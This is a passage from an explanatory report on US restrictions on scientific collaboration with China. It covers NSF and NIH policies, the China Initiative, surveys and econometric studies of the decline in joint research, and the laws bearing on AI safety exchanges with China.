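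Some universities already check more than the lists require. The University of Rochester asks its researchers to contact its export control officer before starting a collaboration with any foreign institution, according to Doyle's *NSF Policy Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities*.

Scientists' main objection is that the bans ignore what the United States gains from working with China. Michelson said that NSF's policy, and OMB's if it took effect, would only harm American science. That goes too far, since refusing to fund work with a Chinese weapons laboratory has an obvious benefit. But his criticism is fair for openly published work with civilian departments, and NSF no longer weighs such cases individually.

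Not all scientific societies oppose the policy outright. FASEB, which represents more than 100,000 researchers, told NSF in November that it shares the aim of "strong research security" and that its remaining recommendations were narrower than before.

### Which AI partners would Americans lose?

The journal *Science* reported that NSF's ban would cover "nearly all Chinese research institutions", in a passage reproduced by the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*. In AI that is an exaggeration. DXY checked the public lists in mid-July and did not find several of China's leading universities under their own names, although a listing can also cover a single laboratory or institute. The Pentagon updated its list that same month, so a researcher would need to check again before relying on this:

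| University | On a list? | Link with AI |
|---|---|---|
| University of Science and Technology of China | Yes | Its graduates founded iFlytek, a speech-recognition company |
| Beihang University | Yes | Research on drones and automated decision-making |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | Yes | Long-established research on language processing |
| Sun Yat-sen University | Yes | Computer vision research |
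| Tsinghua University | Not found | The AI company Zhipu grew out of its research |
| Peking University | Not found | Research on aligning language models with human values |
| Zhejiang University | Not found | The founder of the AI company DeepSeek studied there |
| Fudan University | Not found | Its researchers released an early Chinese chatbot, MOSS |

An American with an NSF grant could therefore keep working with many of the best Chinese AI researchers. But NSF's ban extends to the employees of listed organisations, even if they also work at a university that isn't listed. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, so the grantee could not work with a Tsinghua professor who also works for Zhipu. Two months later, the department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that has hosted international meetings on AI safety.

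NSF's ban on joint work applies only to research that its grants pay for. An AI safety researcher with an NSF grant could still use a private foundation's money to write a paper with researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China, as long as the project was separate from the NSF-funded one and the researcher took no post or funding from the Chinese university.

The lists may also grow. Denis Simon, a former executive vice chancellor of the joint American–Chinese campus Duke Kunshan University, predicted that Moolenaar would use NSF's policy to get more institutions banned, Guancha reported. In October Moolenaar asked the Pentagon to add more institutions and talent programmes to its list. Members of both parties want limits on AI research. At a Select Committee hearing, the Democrat Ro Khanna said that China's army must not be able to exploit American breakthroughs, "not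 quantum, not sensitive AI", according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference*.

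## How did scientists respond to the investigations?

The National Science Foundation's ban is new, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has been acting against scientists' undeclared ties to China since 2018, mostly without prosecutors. NIH wrote to the universities and hospitals that employed the scientists, and by June 2026 more than 120 of them had resigned or lost their jobs. Many other scientists, who had not been accused of anything, told survey researchers that they were afraid.

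### The NIH letters

Michael Lauer, who was in charge of NIH's grants to outside institutions, gave the agency's reasons for the investigations in *Foreign Interference in National Institutes of Health Funding and Grant Making Processes* (2021). He wrote that undeclared foreign jobs, talent awards and grants had led NIH to make ill-informed funding decisions and sometimes to pay for duplicate projects.

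In late 2018 NIH began emailing institutions, eventually about 100, to ask them to investigate particular faculty members. According to *Pall of Suspicion* (Mervis, 2023), it most often alleged that a researcher was using part of a grant to work in China through an undeclared post. NIH testified to Congress that it can also ask for its money back, suspend or end a grant, or pass what it knows to law enforcement (HHS, 2024). A university that depends on NIH therefore had a strong reason to end the scientist's employment.

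By June 2020, 54 of the 189 scientists under investigation had resigned or lost their jobs, according to Mervis (2020), in *Fifty-four scientists have lost their jobs as a result of NIH probe*. By March 2023 it was 103 out of 246. The latest totals come from Valdez, Runko and colleagues (2026), in *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases*, who work at NIH:

| Position on 12 June 2026 | Cases |
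|---|---|
| NIH contacted the institution | 273 |
| NIH found at least one serious violation | 236 |
| The scientist resigned or was dismissed | 122 |
| The scientist stayed, but the institution barred them from NIH grants | 57 |
| NIH found no violation | 10 |
| NIH's review was still open | 26 |
| A court convicted the scientist | 3 |

Scientists were more likely to lose their jobs than to go to prison. The 122 who left their jobs were about 40 times the number convicted, and about six times the number of US-based academics whom prosecutors had indicted under the China Initiative by the end of 2021.

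The NIH investigations were also harder to contest than criminal charges. Anming Hu and Feng Tao could make the government prove its claims in open court, whereas NIH and the universities handled the NIH cases in private. Lauer said this protected the scientists' privacy, and universities treated the cases as personnel matters. Of the five scientists whose cases Mervis described in detail, only one had fought back successfully. She won a large settlement from the university that dismissed her.

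Most of the scientists had failed to disclose something. However, NIH counts any undeclared grant, talent award, patent, company stake or other financial conflict as a serious violation, regardless of intent or harm. The figure of 236 is therefore evidence of poor disclosure, but it does not establish how many people lied or whether dismissal was a fair response.

The inquiries seem to have made institutions and scientists more forthcoming. Only 20 of 158 cases began with a self-disclosure in 2018 and 2019, compared with 65 of 115 from 2020 onwards. NIH presumably wanted this deterrent effect. But scientists left their jobs more often in self-disclosed cases (46 of 85) than in cases that NIH's own staff discovered (47 of 135), possibly because an institution that reports its own employee has often already decided to act.

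About three quarters of the scientists identified themselves as Asian. Valdez and her colleagues call this unsurprising given how China recruits, and the Heritage Foundation uses the same argument to defend the China Initiative. *Pandora's Box* quotes a later statement in which Monica Bertagnolli, then NIH's director, acknowledged that government action had created a "difficult climate" for Asian and Asian American researchers.

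For *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, interviewed 12 scientists, most of whom had worked with China or planned to. Nearly all were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Two had lost access to their NIH funding for several years. Twelve people are too few to show how common this was, but the surveys give a better idea.

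### The Arizona survey

Lee and Li, of the University of Arizona, worked with the Committee of 100 on a survey comparing scientists of Chinese descent with their colleagues (*Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent*, 2021). The Committee also backed Andrew Kim's study of prosecutions.

Researchers collected the names of 75,762 science and engineering faculty, postdocs and graduate students from the websites of 83 leading American universities. Between May and July 2021 they emailed everyone with a Chinese surname, 14,247 people, and an equal number chosen at random from the rest. They received 1,949 usable replies, a response rate of 6.8%. They compared the 658 respondents who said they were of Chinese descent with the 782 who said they were not. The other 509 did not give their background.

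| | Chinese descent | Other descent |
|---|---|---|
| Felt considerable fear or anxiety about US government surveillance | 51% | 12% |
| Felt racially profiled by the US government | 42% | 9% |
| Limited communication with partners in China* | 41% | 13% |
| Decided not to involve China in future projects* | 24% | 6% |
| Ended or suspended joint work early* | 20% | 12% |
| Said the investigations affected their plans to stay in the US** | 42% | 7% |

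\* Among those who had worked with China in the previous three years. \** Among foreign citizens.

The gap between scientists of Chinese descent and other scientists is narrowest for ending joint work, the most drastic of the steps involving Chinese partners, but their reasons differed. Of the 65 scientists of Chinese descent who had ended a project, 51 said they wanted to distance themselves because of the China Initiative, compared with 9 of the 33 others. The survey's evidence that the Initiative broke up existing projects therefore comes mainly from those 51 people. Many more scientists kept working with their partners but talked to them less.

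Citizenship gave only partial reassurance. Among scientists of Chinese descent, 40% of American citizens feared surveillance, compared with 56% of the others.

Universities also contributed to the withdrawal. Scientists who thought their university discouraged work with China were more likely to have limited their communication with partners there (a correlation of 0.36, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The correlation with feeling profiled by the government was weaker, at 0.25. These causes are not really separate, because a university can warn its staff against China when its administrators fear the government. But the correlations suggest that pressure from their own university may affect scientists' behaviour at least as much as prosecutions elsewhere.

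### The PNAS survey

Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed only scientists of Chinese descent for *Caught in the crossfire*, a 2023 paper in the journal PNAS. The 1,304 respondents answered online between December 2021 and March 2022. During that time, a jury convicted Charles Lieber, prosecutors dropped the case against Gang Chen, and the Justice Department ended the Initiative, so many people were thinking about the subject.

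The best-known result is that 72% of respondents did not feel safe as academic researchers. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), the preprint of the same paper, shows that this figure includes 21% who were unsure, so about half said they felt unsafe. Some of the fear had little to do with research. Asked why they felt unsafe, 67% cited government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers and 65% cited anti-Asian hate and violence, according to *Reverse Brain Drain?*, the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' summary of the published paper.

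Among respondents with federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Of all respondents, 61% had considered leaving the United States. But 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology, including most of those who had considered leaving.

### How reliable are the answers?

Advocacy and professional groups helped recruit respondents for the PNAS survey, and the response rate is unknown. People who follow such groups probably worry more than average about investigations, and worried people have more reason to fill in a questionnaire on the subject. The survey's percentages are therefore probably higher than the true figures for all scientists of Chinese descent.

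The Arizona survey is a useful check because Lee and Li drew their sample from university websites. About half of their respondents of Chinese descent also reported fear, though in answer to a different question. Their sample has its own weakness, since more than nine in ten of the people they emailed did not reply. They also asked directly about the Initiative, which may have prompted respondents to blame it. Li and Lee (2022), in *US–China Geopolitical Tensions*, note that Lee has disclosed an outside interest in the Committee of 100, which campaigns on these issues.

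Fear may also have pushed the figures down. Some scientists suspected that the questionnaire was an FBI trap to identify people with Chinese collaborators, and several wrote to Lee to check that it was real. One respondent admitted changing every answer about joint work with China "because of the China Initiative". Fear could have made people more eager to complain or led them to refuse to answer, and nobody knows which reaction was more common.

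Neither team surveyed its respondents before the Initiative began in November 2018. Scientists of Chinese descent may already have been more anxious than their colleagues, especially after the failed cases against Sherry Chen and Xiaoxing Xi in 2015. The comparison group in Arizona shows a large difference between the two populations in 2021, but not how much of it the Initiative caused. The reasons respondents gave are better evidence of the Initiative's effect, although people are not always good judges of why they acted.

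Intentions are weaker evidence than actions. Someone who has "considered leaving" may have thought about it once after reading the news, and a professor who would like to avoid federal grants may still need one to pay students. The Arizona questions about what people did in the previous three years are more informative.

### What scientists gave up

Gang Chen was not the only scientist who wanted to avoid federal grants. In the PNAS survey, 445 people said they intended to avoid them. Of these, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures, while 65% worried that their Chinese partners would put them under suspicion. Clearer forms might therefore help more of them than looser rules on China would. In Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome*, Kai Li, a Princeton computer scientist not involved in the study, said that engineers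 and computer scientists in particular were not applying for grants.

A scientist who gives up NIH money but keeps a partner in Wuhan no longer has to report that partner to NIH. This can defeat the purpose of the investigations, because the government then knows less about the Chinese project. American science also loses the federally funded project.

The comments that Lee and Li collected suggest that people often cut ties with Chinese partners regardless of how sensitive the work was. One ecologist, not knowing whether co-authorship was illegal, ended all joint work with China, even though the data were public and American agencies had produced them. At a university where police had arrested a professor, a graduate student wrote that "any connection, no matter what has been cut off just in case". Dropping a partner in a weapons laboratory improves security, but some officials may count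 every dropped partner as a security gain.

A few people changed their research topics instead. One engineering postdoc chose safer topics over "hot" ones, and a physicist avoided sensitive topics and groups at American weapons laboratories. This is a loss even when no Chinese partner is involved, because it keeps people out of fields that the government considers important.

A mathematics professor stopped hosting visiting scholars from China, although they had contributed a great deal to the laboratory, asking, "Who knows what will happen?" An engineer who was not Asian stopped taking volunteer visitors after warnings from the university. Ending visits also ends the informal contact through which scientists find new partners, and that loss may not show up in publications for years.

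The surveys contain less evidence about trips that Americans themselves gave up. In the Arizona survey, 39% of those who had ended a collaboration blamed travel bans or visa problems. These are obstacles rather than choices made out of fear, and the pandemic had already closed many borders.

### How many left?

Xie and colleagues also tracked moves abroad by searching a database of more than 200 million papers for people with Chinese surnames who first published from an American institution and later from a foreign one. They found 19,955 such moves between 2010 and 2021. The yearly number rose from 900 to 2,621, and the share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67%.

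The count includes people at every career stage, and a doctoral student who published one paper in Ohio and then went home counts as much as a tenured professor who resigned. Moves also appear late, because a scientist's new address appears only when their next paper comes out. Some moves dated to 2019 must have begun before the Initiative was announced.

Departures rose by 75% after the Initiative began, according to the Stanford summary, but the preprint's yearly figures for moves to China alone do not show a sharp break. These moves totaled 715 in 2015, 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021, so they grew by about 49% in the three years before the Initiative and 40% in the three years after it began. The Initiative may have kept a rising trend going that would otherwise have slowed, but the figures cannot show that it started the trend.

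Later counts use different definitions, so they cannot simply extend the series:

- Stanford Center on China’s Economy and Institutions' *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026) counts scientists returning to China from all countries. The number rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. More than half of the nearly 10,000 returnees came from the United States.
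- Researchers at Princeton and Harvard have a preliminary count of 668 tenured or tenure-track scientists of Chinese descent who left American institutions for other countries between 2022 and 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* reported it in November, according to a column by Hu Xijin (2026), a Chinese commentator.
- CNN counted at least 85 researchers who had moved from American jobs to full-time posts in China since 2024, more than half of them in 2025, according to the same column.

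The Princeton and Harvard figure is the most useful for judging the loss of established scientists. It averages about 130 or 150 people a year, depending on how much of the period it covers. This is far below the 2,621 moves in 2021, mainly because the figure leaves out students and postdocs. It also starts in the year the Initiative ended.

Most Chinese scientists who train in the United States still stay there. Of the Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 2017 and 2019, 83% were living there in 2023, according to National Science Foundation data reported by the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). The rate was similar for Indians, at 86%, but lower for South Koreans, at 50%.

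Universities also kept hiring. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) examined 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent at American universities and found that about half had started after 2018. The study covers only professors still in their posts, so it cannot show how many left, but the finding is hard to reconcile with a widespread departure from American computer science.

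### Other reasons to leave

China had been trying to attract scientists for years. The Stanford summary of the PNAS paper lists growing research budgets, high social prestige, attractive pay and capable assistants. These could explain much of the growth in moves to China before 2018 and some of it afterwards. They do not explain moves to third countries, which also increased, from about 470 in 2010 to about 865 in 2021 if the published percentages are right.

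The pandemic could have pushed the figures either way. Anti-Asian violence gave people a reason to leave, while closed borders and cancelled flights made it harder to go. Visa rules mattered mostly to younger people. Li and Lee point out that in 2018 the US government cut visas for Chinese students in some high-technology subjects from five years to one, and in 2020 it barred students and scholars with links to China's military. Both measures came at about the same time as the Initiative, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects from the Initiative's.

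Cuts to American research funding are a strong competing explanation for departures since 2025. For *Before the Exodus?* (2026), Azoulay, Sadun and Scur surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists of all origins shortly after the government began ending and freezing grants. The share who thought they were likely to stay in the United States was 21 percentage points lower than the share who recalled thinking so six months earlier. Foreign universities have been recruiting American researchers with promises of stable funding, according to Fortune's *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (2026). Chinese-born scientists who leave now may be reacting to the cuts, to the new investigations that lawyers reported in 2026, or to both.

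In 2025 the statistician Jun Liu gave up a tenured chair at Harvard to join Tsinghua University, partly to be near his mother and build a new department. The pay was no better. He also complained that anti-Chinese feeling in the United States had made cooperation very difficult. He accepted Tsinghua's offer shortly before the 2024 election, so the later grant cuts cannot have caused his decision. After the move he had to cancel joint projects with former Harvard colleagues, because naming him as a co-author might have got them into trouble.

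## Did joint research fall, and did the law cause it?

Jun Liu's cancelled projects with his former Harvard colleagues are part of a wider decline. Scientists in the United States and China have published fewer papers together since 2019, and most studies find that scientists with partners in the other country have since done worse than similar scientists without such partners. Researchers who study the decline mostly blame political tension. But the China Initiative, the NIH inquiries, new visa limits and the trade war all began in 2018, so they cannot tell how much damage each one did.

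### The fall since 2019

According to OECD figures in Research Professional News' *US-China research collaboration has dropped rapidly since 2019*, US–China joint papers grew steadily from the 1990s, peaked in 2019 and then fell markedly, while co-authorship between China and the European Union kept rising.

Wagner and Cai (2022), in *Changes in co-publication patterns*, measured papers with authors in both the US and China as a share of all papers in Web of Science, a database of journal articles. That share fell from 2.71% in 2019 to 2.36% in 2021. As a share of China's papers, joint papers fell from about 12% in 2016 to 8% in 2021.

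The decline continued after the pandemic. Scientific American reported that the share of China's papers with American co-authors fell by 6.4% from its 2017 peak to 2023, the largest fall for any country in the analysis. The 6.4% is probably in percentage points. If so, and if the peak was near Wagner and Cai's 12%, the share roughly halved.

In 2018, 26.6% of China's papers, about 110,000, had a foreign co-author. By 2023 the share had fallen by 7.2%, but China's total output had almost doubled to 759,000 papers. Even if the fall was 7.2 percentage points, the number of papers with foreign co-authors rose by about a third. Global Neighbours (2025), however, found that the number of papers by Chinese and foreign co-authors has been falling since 2020 at the latest.

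The volume of joint research between China and the United States seems to have fallen. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, tracks research on technologies it considers critical. Its figures in The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* show that joint work peaked in 2019 and then fell, and that the fall is steeper after adjusting for the overall growth in research. The United States is still China's largest research partner.

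### Other possible causes

The downturn coincided with the China Initiative and similar measures, and the institute's analysts conclude from this in The Strategist that security policies are having an effect. They may be right, but the timing is weak evidence because so much else was changing.

One rival explanation is that China now publishes so many more papers that other countries' joint work makes up a smaller share of the world total. The share of papers with both American and European authors also fell, from 4.49% in 2016 to 4.17% in 2021, although US prosecutors were not investigating professors for working with Europeans. But that was a fall of 7% in five years, while the US–China share fell by 13% in two, so China's growth can explain only part of the US–China decline.

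Joint research may also have fallen because fewer people were moving between the two countries. An analysis cited by Nature found that 78.5% of US–China papers had at least one Chinese author who worked at an American institution or had returned to China after studying in the United States. If fewer Chinese students and visitors come, the number of joint papers will eventually fall, even if researchers don't fear investigation by the FBI.

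Some of the decline may also reflect changes in the affiliations authors list. A paper can count as a US–China collaboration because a single scientist lists posts in both countries. Wagner and Cai found that authors with addresses in more than one country became less common on US–China papers between 2018 and 2021, and suggested that fewer people held dual posts. Some may instead have kept the Chinese post but stopped listing it, which would remove a continuing collaboration from the count.

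China's government also changed its policy in March 2020, when it stopped encouraging its academics to publish in international journals (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, *Building a Wall Around Science*, 2024). The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* describes growing scientific nationalism in both countries.

Wagner and Cai used Europe to test whether the pandemic caused the fall in US–China joint research. If it had been the main cause, China's joint work with Europe should have fallen too, and it did not. This is a sensible test, but it cannot rule out causes that affected only travel to the United States. Wagner and Cai themselves report that the number of visas for Chinese students in 2020 was a tenth of the pre-pandemic figure.

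### Difference in differences

Other researchers have applied the same idea to individual scientists, using a method called difference in differences. They choose a group that the new policies probably affected and a similar group that the policies probably did not, then compare how much each group's results changed. Here is an invented example, using the average number of citations to each scientist's papers per year:

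| American scientists with partners in | Before 2018 | After 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 100 | 80 | −20% |
| Other countries | 50 | 45 | −10% |

Citations fell by 20% in the group that worked with China and by 10% in the comparison group. Both groups may have lost citations because of the pandemic or because recent papers have had less time to attract them, but those causes should affect everyone about equally. The researcher attributes the difference of 10 percentage points to something about working with China.

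The groups can start at different levels, but they must have been on parallel paths before the policies began, which researchers check by looking at earlier years. Even then, the method cannot separate the effects of two China-related events that happened at the same time, such as a wave of prosecutions and a visa restriction. It also understates the damage if the policies hurt the comparison group too. For example, news of an arrest might frighten a Chinese-born chemist in that group whose only foreign partners are German.

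Four studies use this method. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, by Ruixue Jia and three colleagues, follows American scientists with Chinese partners. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) do the same in their study of funding, *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*. *Scientific Isolation?*, by Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), follows scientists in China who had American partners. Flynn and colleagues study both countries, but they group researchers in the United States by ethnicity, inferred from names, rather than by partner.

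| Study | Group probably affected | Comparison group | Periods compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 US life scientists with partners in China | 78,086 with partners in other countries | 2015–18 and 2019–21 |
| Li and colleagues | 6,926 US scientists with at least three papers with Chinese partners | 13,685 with partners in other countries | 2014–18 and 2019–23 |
| Aghion and colleagues | 23,662 scientists in China who relied on American co-authors | 17,858 who relied on European co-authors | 2013–18 and 2019–21 |
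| Flynn and colleagues, United States | 45,177 ethnically Chinese researchers | 228,139 other researchers | 2013–15 and 2016–19 |
| Flynn and colleagues, China | 5,983 scientists who mainly drew on American papers | 5,994 who mainly drew on British papers | 2013–15 and 2016–19 |

### Losses in the United States

Jia and colleagues found that life scientists with Chinese partners published about 2% fewer biomedical papers after 2018, relative to the comparison group. Citations to those papers fell by about 10%. The scientists may have done less important work, or others may have become reluctant to cite them, and it is impossible to tell from the data which explanation is right. The scientists did not make up for the lost Chinese collaborations by working more with partners in other countries.

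Before 2019, the scientists with Chinese partners already published about twice as many biomedical papers a year as the comparison group, and their work received more than three times as many citations. Jia's team adjusted the comparison group to resemble the scientists with Chinese partners more closely and got nearly the same results. This makes it less likely that the loss simply reflects a difference between prominent and ordinary scientists.

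The losses were larger in fields that depended more on NIH money, as one would expect if the NIH inquiries caused them. They were also larger in fields with more US–China collaboration, and this second pattern was stronger. However, scientists at universities with publicly known NIH investigations did no worse than scientists elsewhere. The inquiries may have frightened people across the country, which would fit the surveys, or something else may have caused much of the loss.

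Li and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2023, scientists with Chinese partners received 17.5% less federal research funding a year than expected from the comparison group. They may have applied less often, or reviewers may have rejected them more often. In the PNAS survey, many grant holders of Chinese descent wanted to avoid applying again, which suggests that fewer applications explain at least part of the shortfall.

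By the end of 2021, 8% of the scientists with Chinese partners had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the others. The study counts people as having stopped if they publish nothing for three years, so it cannot distinguish someone who took a job at a technology company from someone who gave up research.

Many of those who stayed changed topics. Li's team measured this by checking whether scientists' new papers cited different journals from their old ones. Those who kept to their old topics lost federal funding relative to the comparison group, while those who switched lost no significant amount. Switching may not explain the difference, because scientists with large laboratories and plenty of ideas may find it easier both to switch and to win grants. In sensitive fields such as nanotechnology, those who switched lost even more funding. Switching also didn't clearly protect scientists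 of Asian descent or younger scientists.

Flynn and colleagues found a loss of research output that did not depend on having a Chinese collaborator. After 2015, ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States published about 8% fewer papers than similar colleagues, and 11% fewer in American journals. They were also 10% more likely to stop publishing. The loss was much the same for people with no apparent professional ties to China. It was smaller, 5–6%, for people with a Chinese surname and a non-Chinese first name, many of whom probably grew up in the United States.

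If this is right, studies that compare scientists with and without Chinese partners understate the damage, because their comparison groups include ethnically Chinese scientists who were also harmed. Li's team found a hint of this problem, since scientists of Asian descent who had no Chinese partners changed topics about as much as those who did.

The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. The 2025 revision of the Flynn paper puts it at 8% to 11%, but the first version put it at up to 6%, according to Lim (2024) in Fortune. It is also puzzling that the fall began in 2016, because researchers would have done much of the work for papers published that year before Donald Trump's campaign had gone far.

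The results for students are easier to interpret. Flynn's team collected the CVs of 129,223 doctoral students from ORCID, a website where academics list their education and jobs. From 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to start a doctorate in the United States. Those who graduated from an American university became 4% less likely to take their first job in the United States. People who post a CV on ORCID tend to publish more than those who don't, so the percentages may not apply to all students.

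Flynn and colleagues estimate that about 5,760 Chinese citizens who would otherwise have started American doctorates between 2016 and 2019 did not. Many ethnically Chinese students went to other English-speaking countries instead, but they did not become more likely to enrol in China. Their absence may also explain part of the fall in American output, since doctoral students do much of the laboratory work and some would later have become co-authors.

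### Losses in China

Aghion and colleagues compared two groups of researchers in China, those who had relied on American co-authors and those who had relied on Europeans. China's border closures and new publishing incentives should have affected both groups, which gives this study an advantage over the American ones. After 2018, the researchers who had relied on Americans published only about 1% fewer papers than the other group, but they lost 6% of their citations and 9% of their papers in the most-cited 5% of journals in each subject.

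The Chinese scientists found new co-authors at the same rate as before, but the new co-authors had weaker citation records than the Americans they replaced. The scientists who had been most cited were affected most, with the top third losing about 13% of their citations a year, compared with 6% for the middle third.

The loss also depended on the American partner's role. In most laboratory sciences, the last author on a paper is the senior scientist who guided the project and provided resources, while middle authors usually had supporting roles. Chinese researchers whose American partners were typically last authors published 23% fewer papers in top journals, while those whose partners were typically middle authors saw almost no decline. This pattern is hard to explain unless the American partners mattered to the work.

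The estimates rely heavily on statistical adjustment. Without it, the two groups often moved differently from year to year even before 2018. Aghion's team acknowledges that an earlier study with a similar design, by two researchers who also co-wrote the 2026 funding study, found a considerably smaller effect.

Flynn and colleagues found no significant loss of output in China. This conflicts less with Aghion's result than it seems to, because Flynn's team studied people who cited American papers, not people who wrote papers with Americans. A scientist in China who loses an American co-author can still read American research. Their data also end in 2019, only a year after the main restrictions began.

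They did find that Chinese scientists were citing less American work. From 2016 the American share of the references in Chinese papers fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to the British share, and the fall was larger for recent, highly cited research. On average, American papers cited Chinese work as often as before, but US teams with ethnically Chinese members cited it less, possibly to avoid drawing attention to a connection with China.

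### Which country lost more?

Aghion and colleagues argue that China lost more than the United States. Their estimate of the loss per affected scientist is close to Jia's, but more scientists in China were affected. In 2018 about 146,000 researchers in China had American co-authors, while 99,000 in the United States had Chinese ones. Joint papers also usually had more Chinese authors than American ones.

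They estimate that without the restrictions, scientists in China would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 60,000, but the true national loss may be much smaller. The loss they measured directly, among their 23,662 researchers, was 355 top-journal papers a year, or about 1% of China's total. To estimate the national loss, they took the fall in the American share of China's top-journal papers, from 12% in 2017 to 7% in 2021, and multiplied it by four, because the researchers in their sample had lost about four times as much as the Americans' share of the authorship. But they had chosen researchers who relied heavily on Americans, and others could probably replace an American partner more easily.

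Jia and colleagues offer some independent support, though only as a correlation across fields. In the fields where American scientists lost the most citations, both countries' output grew more slowly relative to the rest of the world, and the link was stronger for China.

These comparisons count papers and citations but not people. The United States lost doctoral students it would otherwise have trained, and some of its established researchers stopped publishing. China probably lost more highly cited papers, but it is training large numbers of scientists who can fill the gap. Aghion's team suspects that Europe gained most from the split.

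The studies mostly cover ordinary published science, and none measures whether the restrictions achieved their aim of reducing the flow of sensitive technology to the Chinese military. Supporters of the restrictions might welcome a larger loss in China, but that wouldn't show the restrictions had worked.

### Prosecutions, visas, trade and the pandemic

Of the other possible causes, the pandemic is the easiest to judge. It did not start the losses, because those in Jia's study began in 2019 and Flynn's data stop before the virus spread. It may have made the losses of 2020 and 2021 larger, especially for Americans whose partners were behind China's closed borders.

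Visa limits are harder to rule out as a cause. Flynn's team cites evidence that the refusal rate for Chinese students did not jump in 2016, when their enrolment began to fall, so refusals probably did not start the decline. The new visa limits of 2018 and 2020 could still have made it worse. The researcher John Haupt told Times Higher Education that academic visits had helped scientists meet future partners, and warned that causes acting at the same time would be "difficult to disentangle".

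The trade war did not bar anyone from writing papers, so if it had an effect, it was probably by making the United States seem more hostile. Flynn's team thinks this perceived hostility explains more than any formal policy. Their best evidence, besides the early start, is that ethnically Chinese students became less likely to enrol at universities in Republican-leaning states but not in Democratic-leaning ones, although federal visa rules and prosecutions applied in both. Only two universities supplied usable data on applications. Applications from Chinese citizens fell by about a third at the one in a Republican-leaning state and did not fall at the one in a Democratic-leaning state.

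If hostility was already driving students away in 2016, the China Initiative cannot have started that trend. It may still have reduced joint research, because professors choosing co-authors face different risks from students choosing a country, and joint papers kept growing until about the time the Initiative began.

Separating the effects of the prosecutions from those of the NIH inquiries is even harder, because the two began within three months of each other. Aghion's team calls the shock it studies "the China Initiative" but defines it to include all the research restrictions of 2018. Jia's team attributes its results to the NIH investigations. Both teams measure what changed after almost the same date, so their different labels are not evidence of which policy caused the change. The most direct evidence on the Initiative is the Arizona survey, in which most scientists of Chinese descent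 who had ended a project cited the Initiative as a reason.

A better test would use the dates and places of cases such as Feng Tao's in Kansas and Anming Hu's in Tennessee. If a case frightened a professor's colleagues, their joint papers with researchers in China should have fallen soon afterwards, and earlier than those at similar universities without a case. The test could miss fear that spread nationwide through the news. Such fear may be why Jia found no extra loss at universities with known investigations.

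Most open research with Chinese universities remained lawful throughout these years. Any effect the government's campaigns had on it came mainly from frightening scientists, interrupting their funding and making universities more cautious. The studies are good evidence that political tension reduced joint research and harmed the people who did it, but they are not enough to estimate how much of this was due to the China Initiative.

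### The missing study of the Wolf Amendment

The Wolf Amendment forbids some joint research, but none of these studies isolates its effect. Congress passed the ban in April 2011, and the studies' main before-and-after comparisons of publications start in 2011 or later, so they cannot show what changed when the ban began.

The closest evidence is Wagner and Cai's breakdown by field. Joint US–China papers were especially common in space science, computer science, geoscience and molecular biology. Of these four fields, only space science had a larger share of joint papers in 2021 than in 2020, which seems odd because the ban should matter most there.

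This growth does not rule out an effect from the ban. The ban could have cut joint work sharply in 2011, with growth resuming later from a lower level. Wagner and Cai also count any paper with at least one author in each country, even if the other authors come from a dozen other countries. Astronomers often work in large multinational teams, which NASA's rule generally allows. The growth could therefore consist entirely of papers that the ban permits.

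A proper study would need publication records from several years before 2011 and would have to separate papers by only American and Chinese institutions from papers that also involve a third country. It could then compare scientists who held NASA grants before the ban with scientists in the same fields who held National Science Foundation grants, which the ban does not cover. If the ban worked as written, the NASA group's two-country papers with China should have fallen after 2011 relative to the other group's. The study could also check the NASA group's papers with another country, such as Japan. If those fell too, that would point to another cause, such as a smaller NASA budget.

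Papers by US and Chinese researchers with co-authors from a third country would be just as informative. If these increased while papers with only US and Chinese authors decreased, the ban may have changed author lists more than it reduced contact with China.

The researchers would have to identify NASA-funded scientists from grant records, because scientists worried about the ban might leave NASA out of their acknowledgements. The Select Committee's search relied on those acknowledgements and could find only published papers, not projects the ban had deterred. The ban's effect might be small for the years when NASA rarely checked compliance. NASA's warnings to grant holders in 2026 will allow a second test, of whether a higher risk of getting caught affects joint research.

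## Which US laws apply to AI safety exchanges with China?

Most contact between Americans and Chinese about AI safety is lawful, as was much of the joint research that scientists gave up after 2018. As of early December 2026, no federal law generally forbids Americans from discussing the dangers of AI with Chinese researchers or writing papers with them, but several laws restrict some of this contact. Some of these laws apply depending on who pays for the contact or who the Chinese partner is, while export law depends largely on whether the information is public.

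### The official dialogue

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI talks in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise them. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and announced that the dialogue now existed. The United States had also proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that on 26 September, after a summit in Washington, both governments said they had agreed to set up a channel for such incidents.

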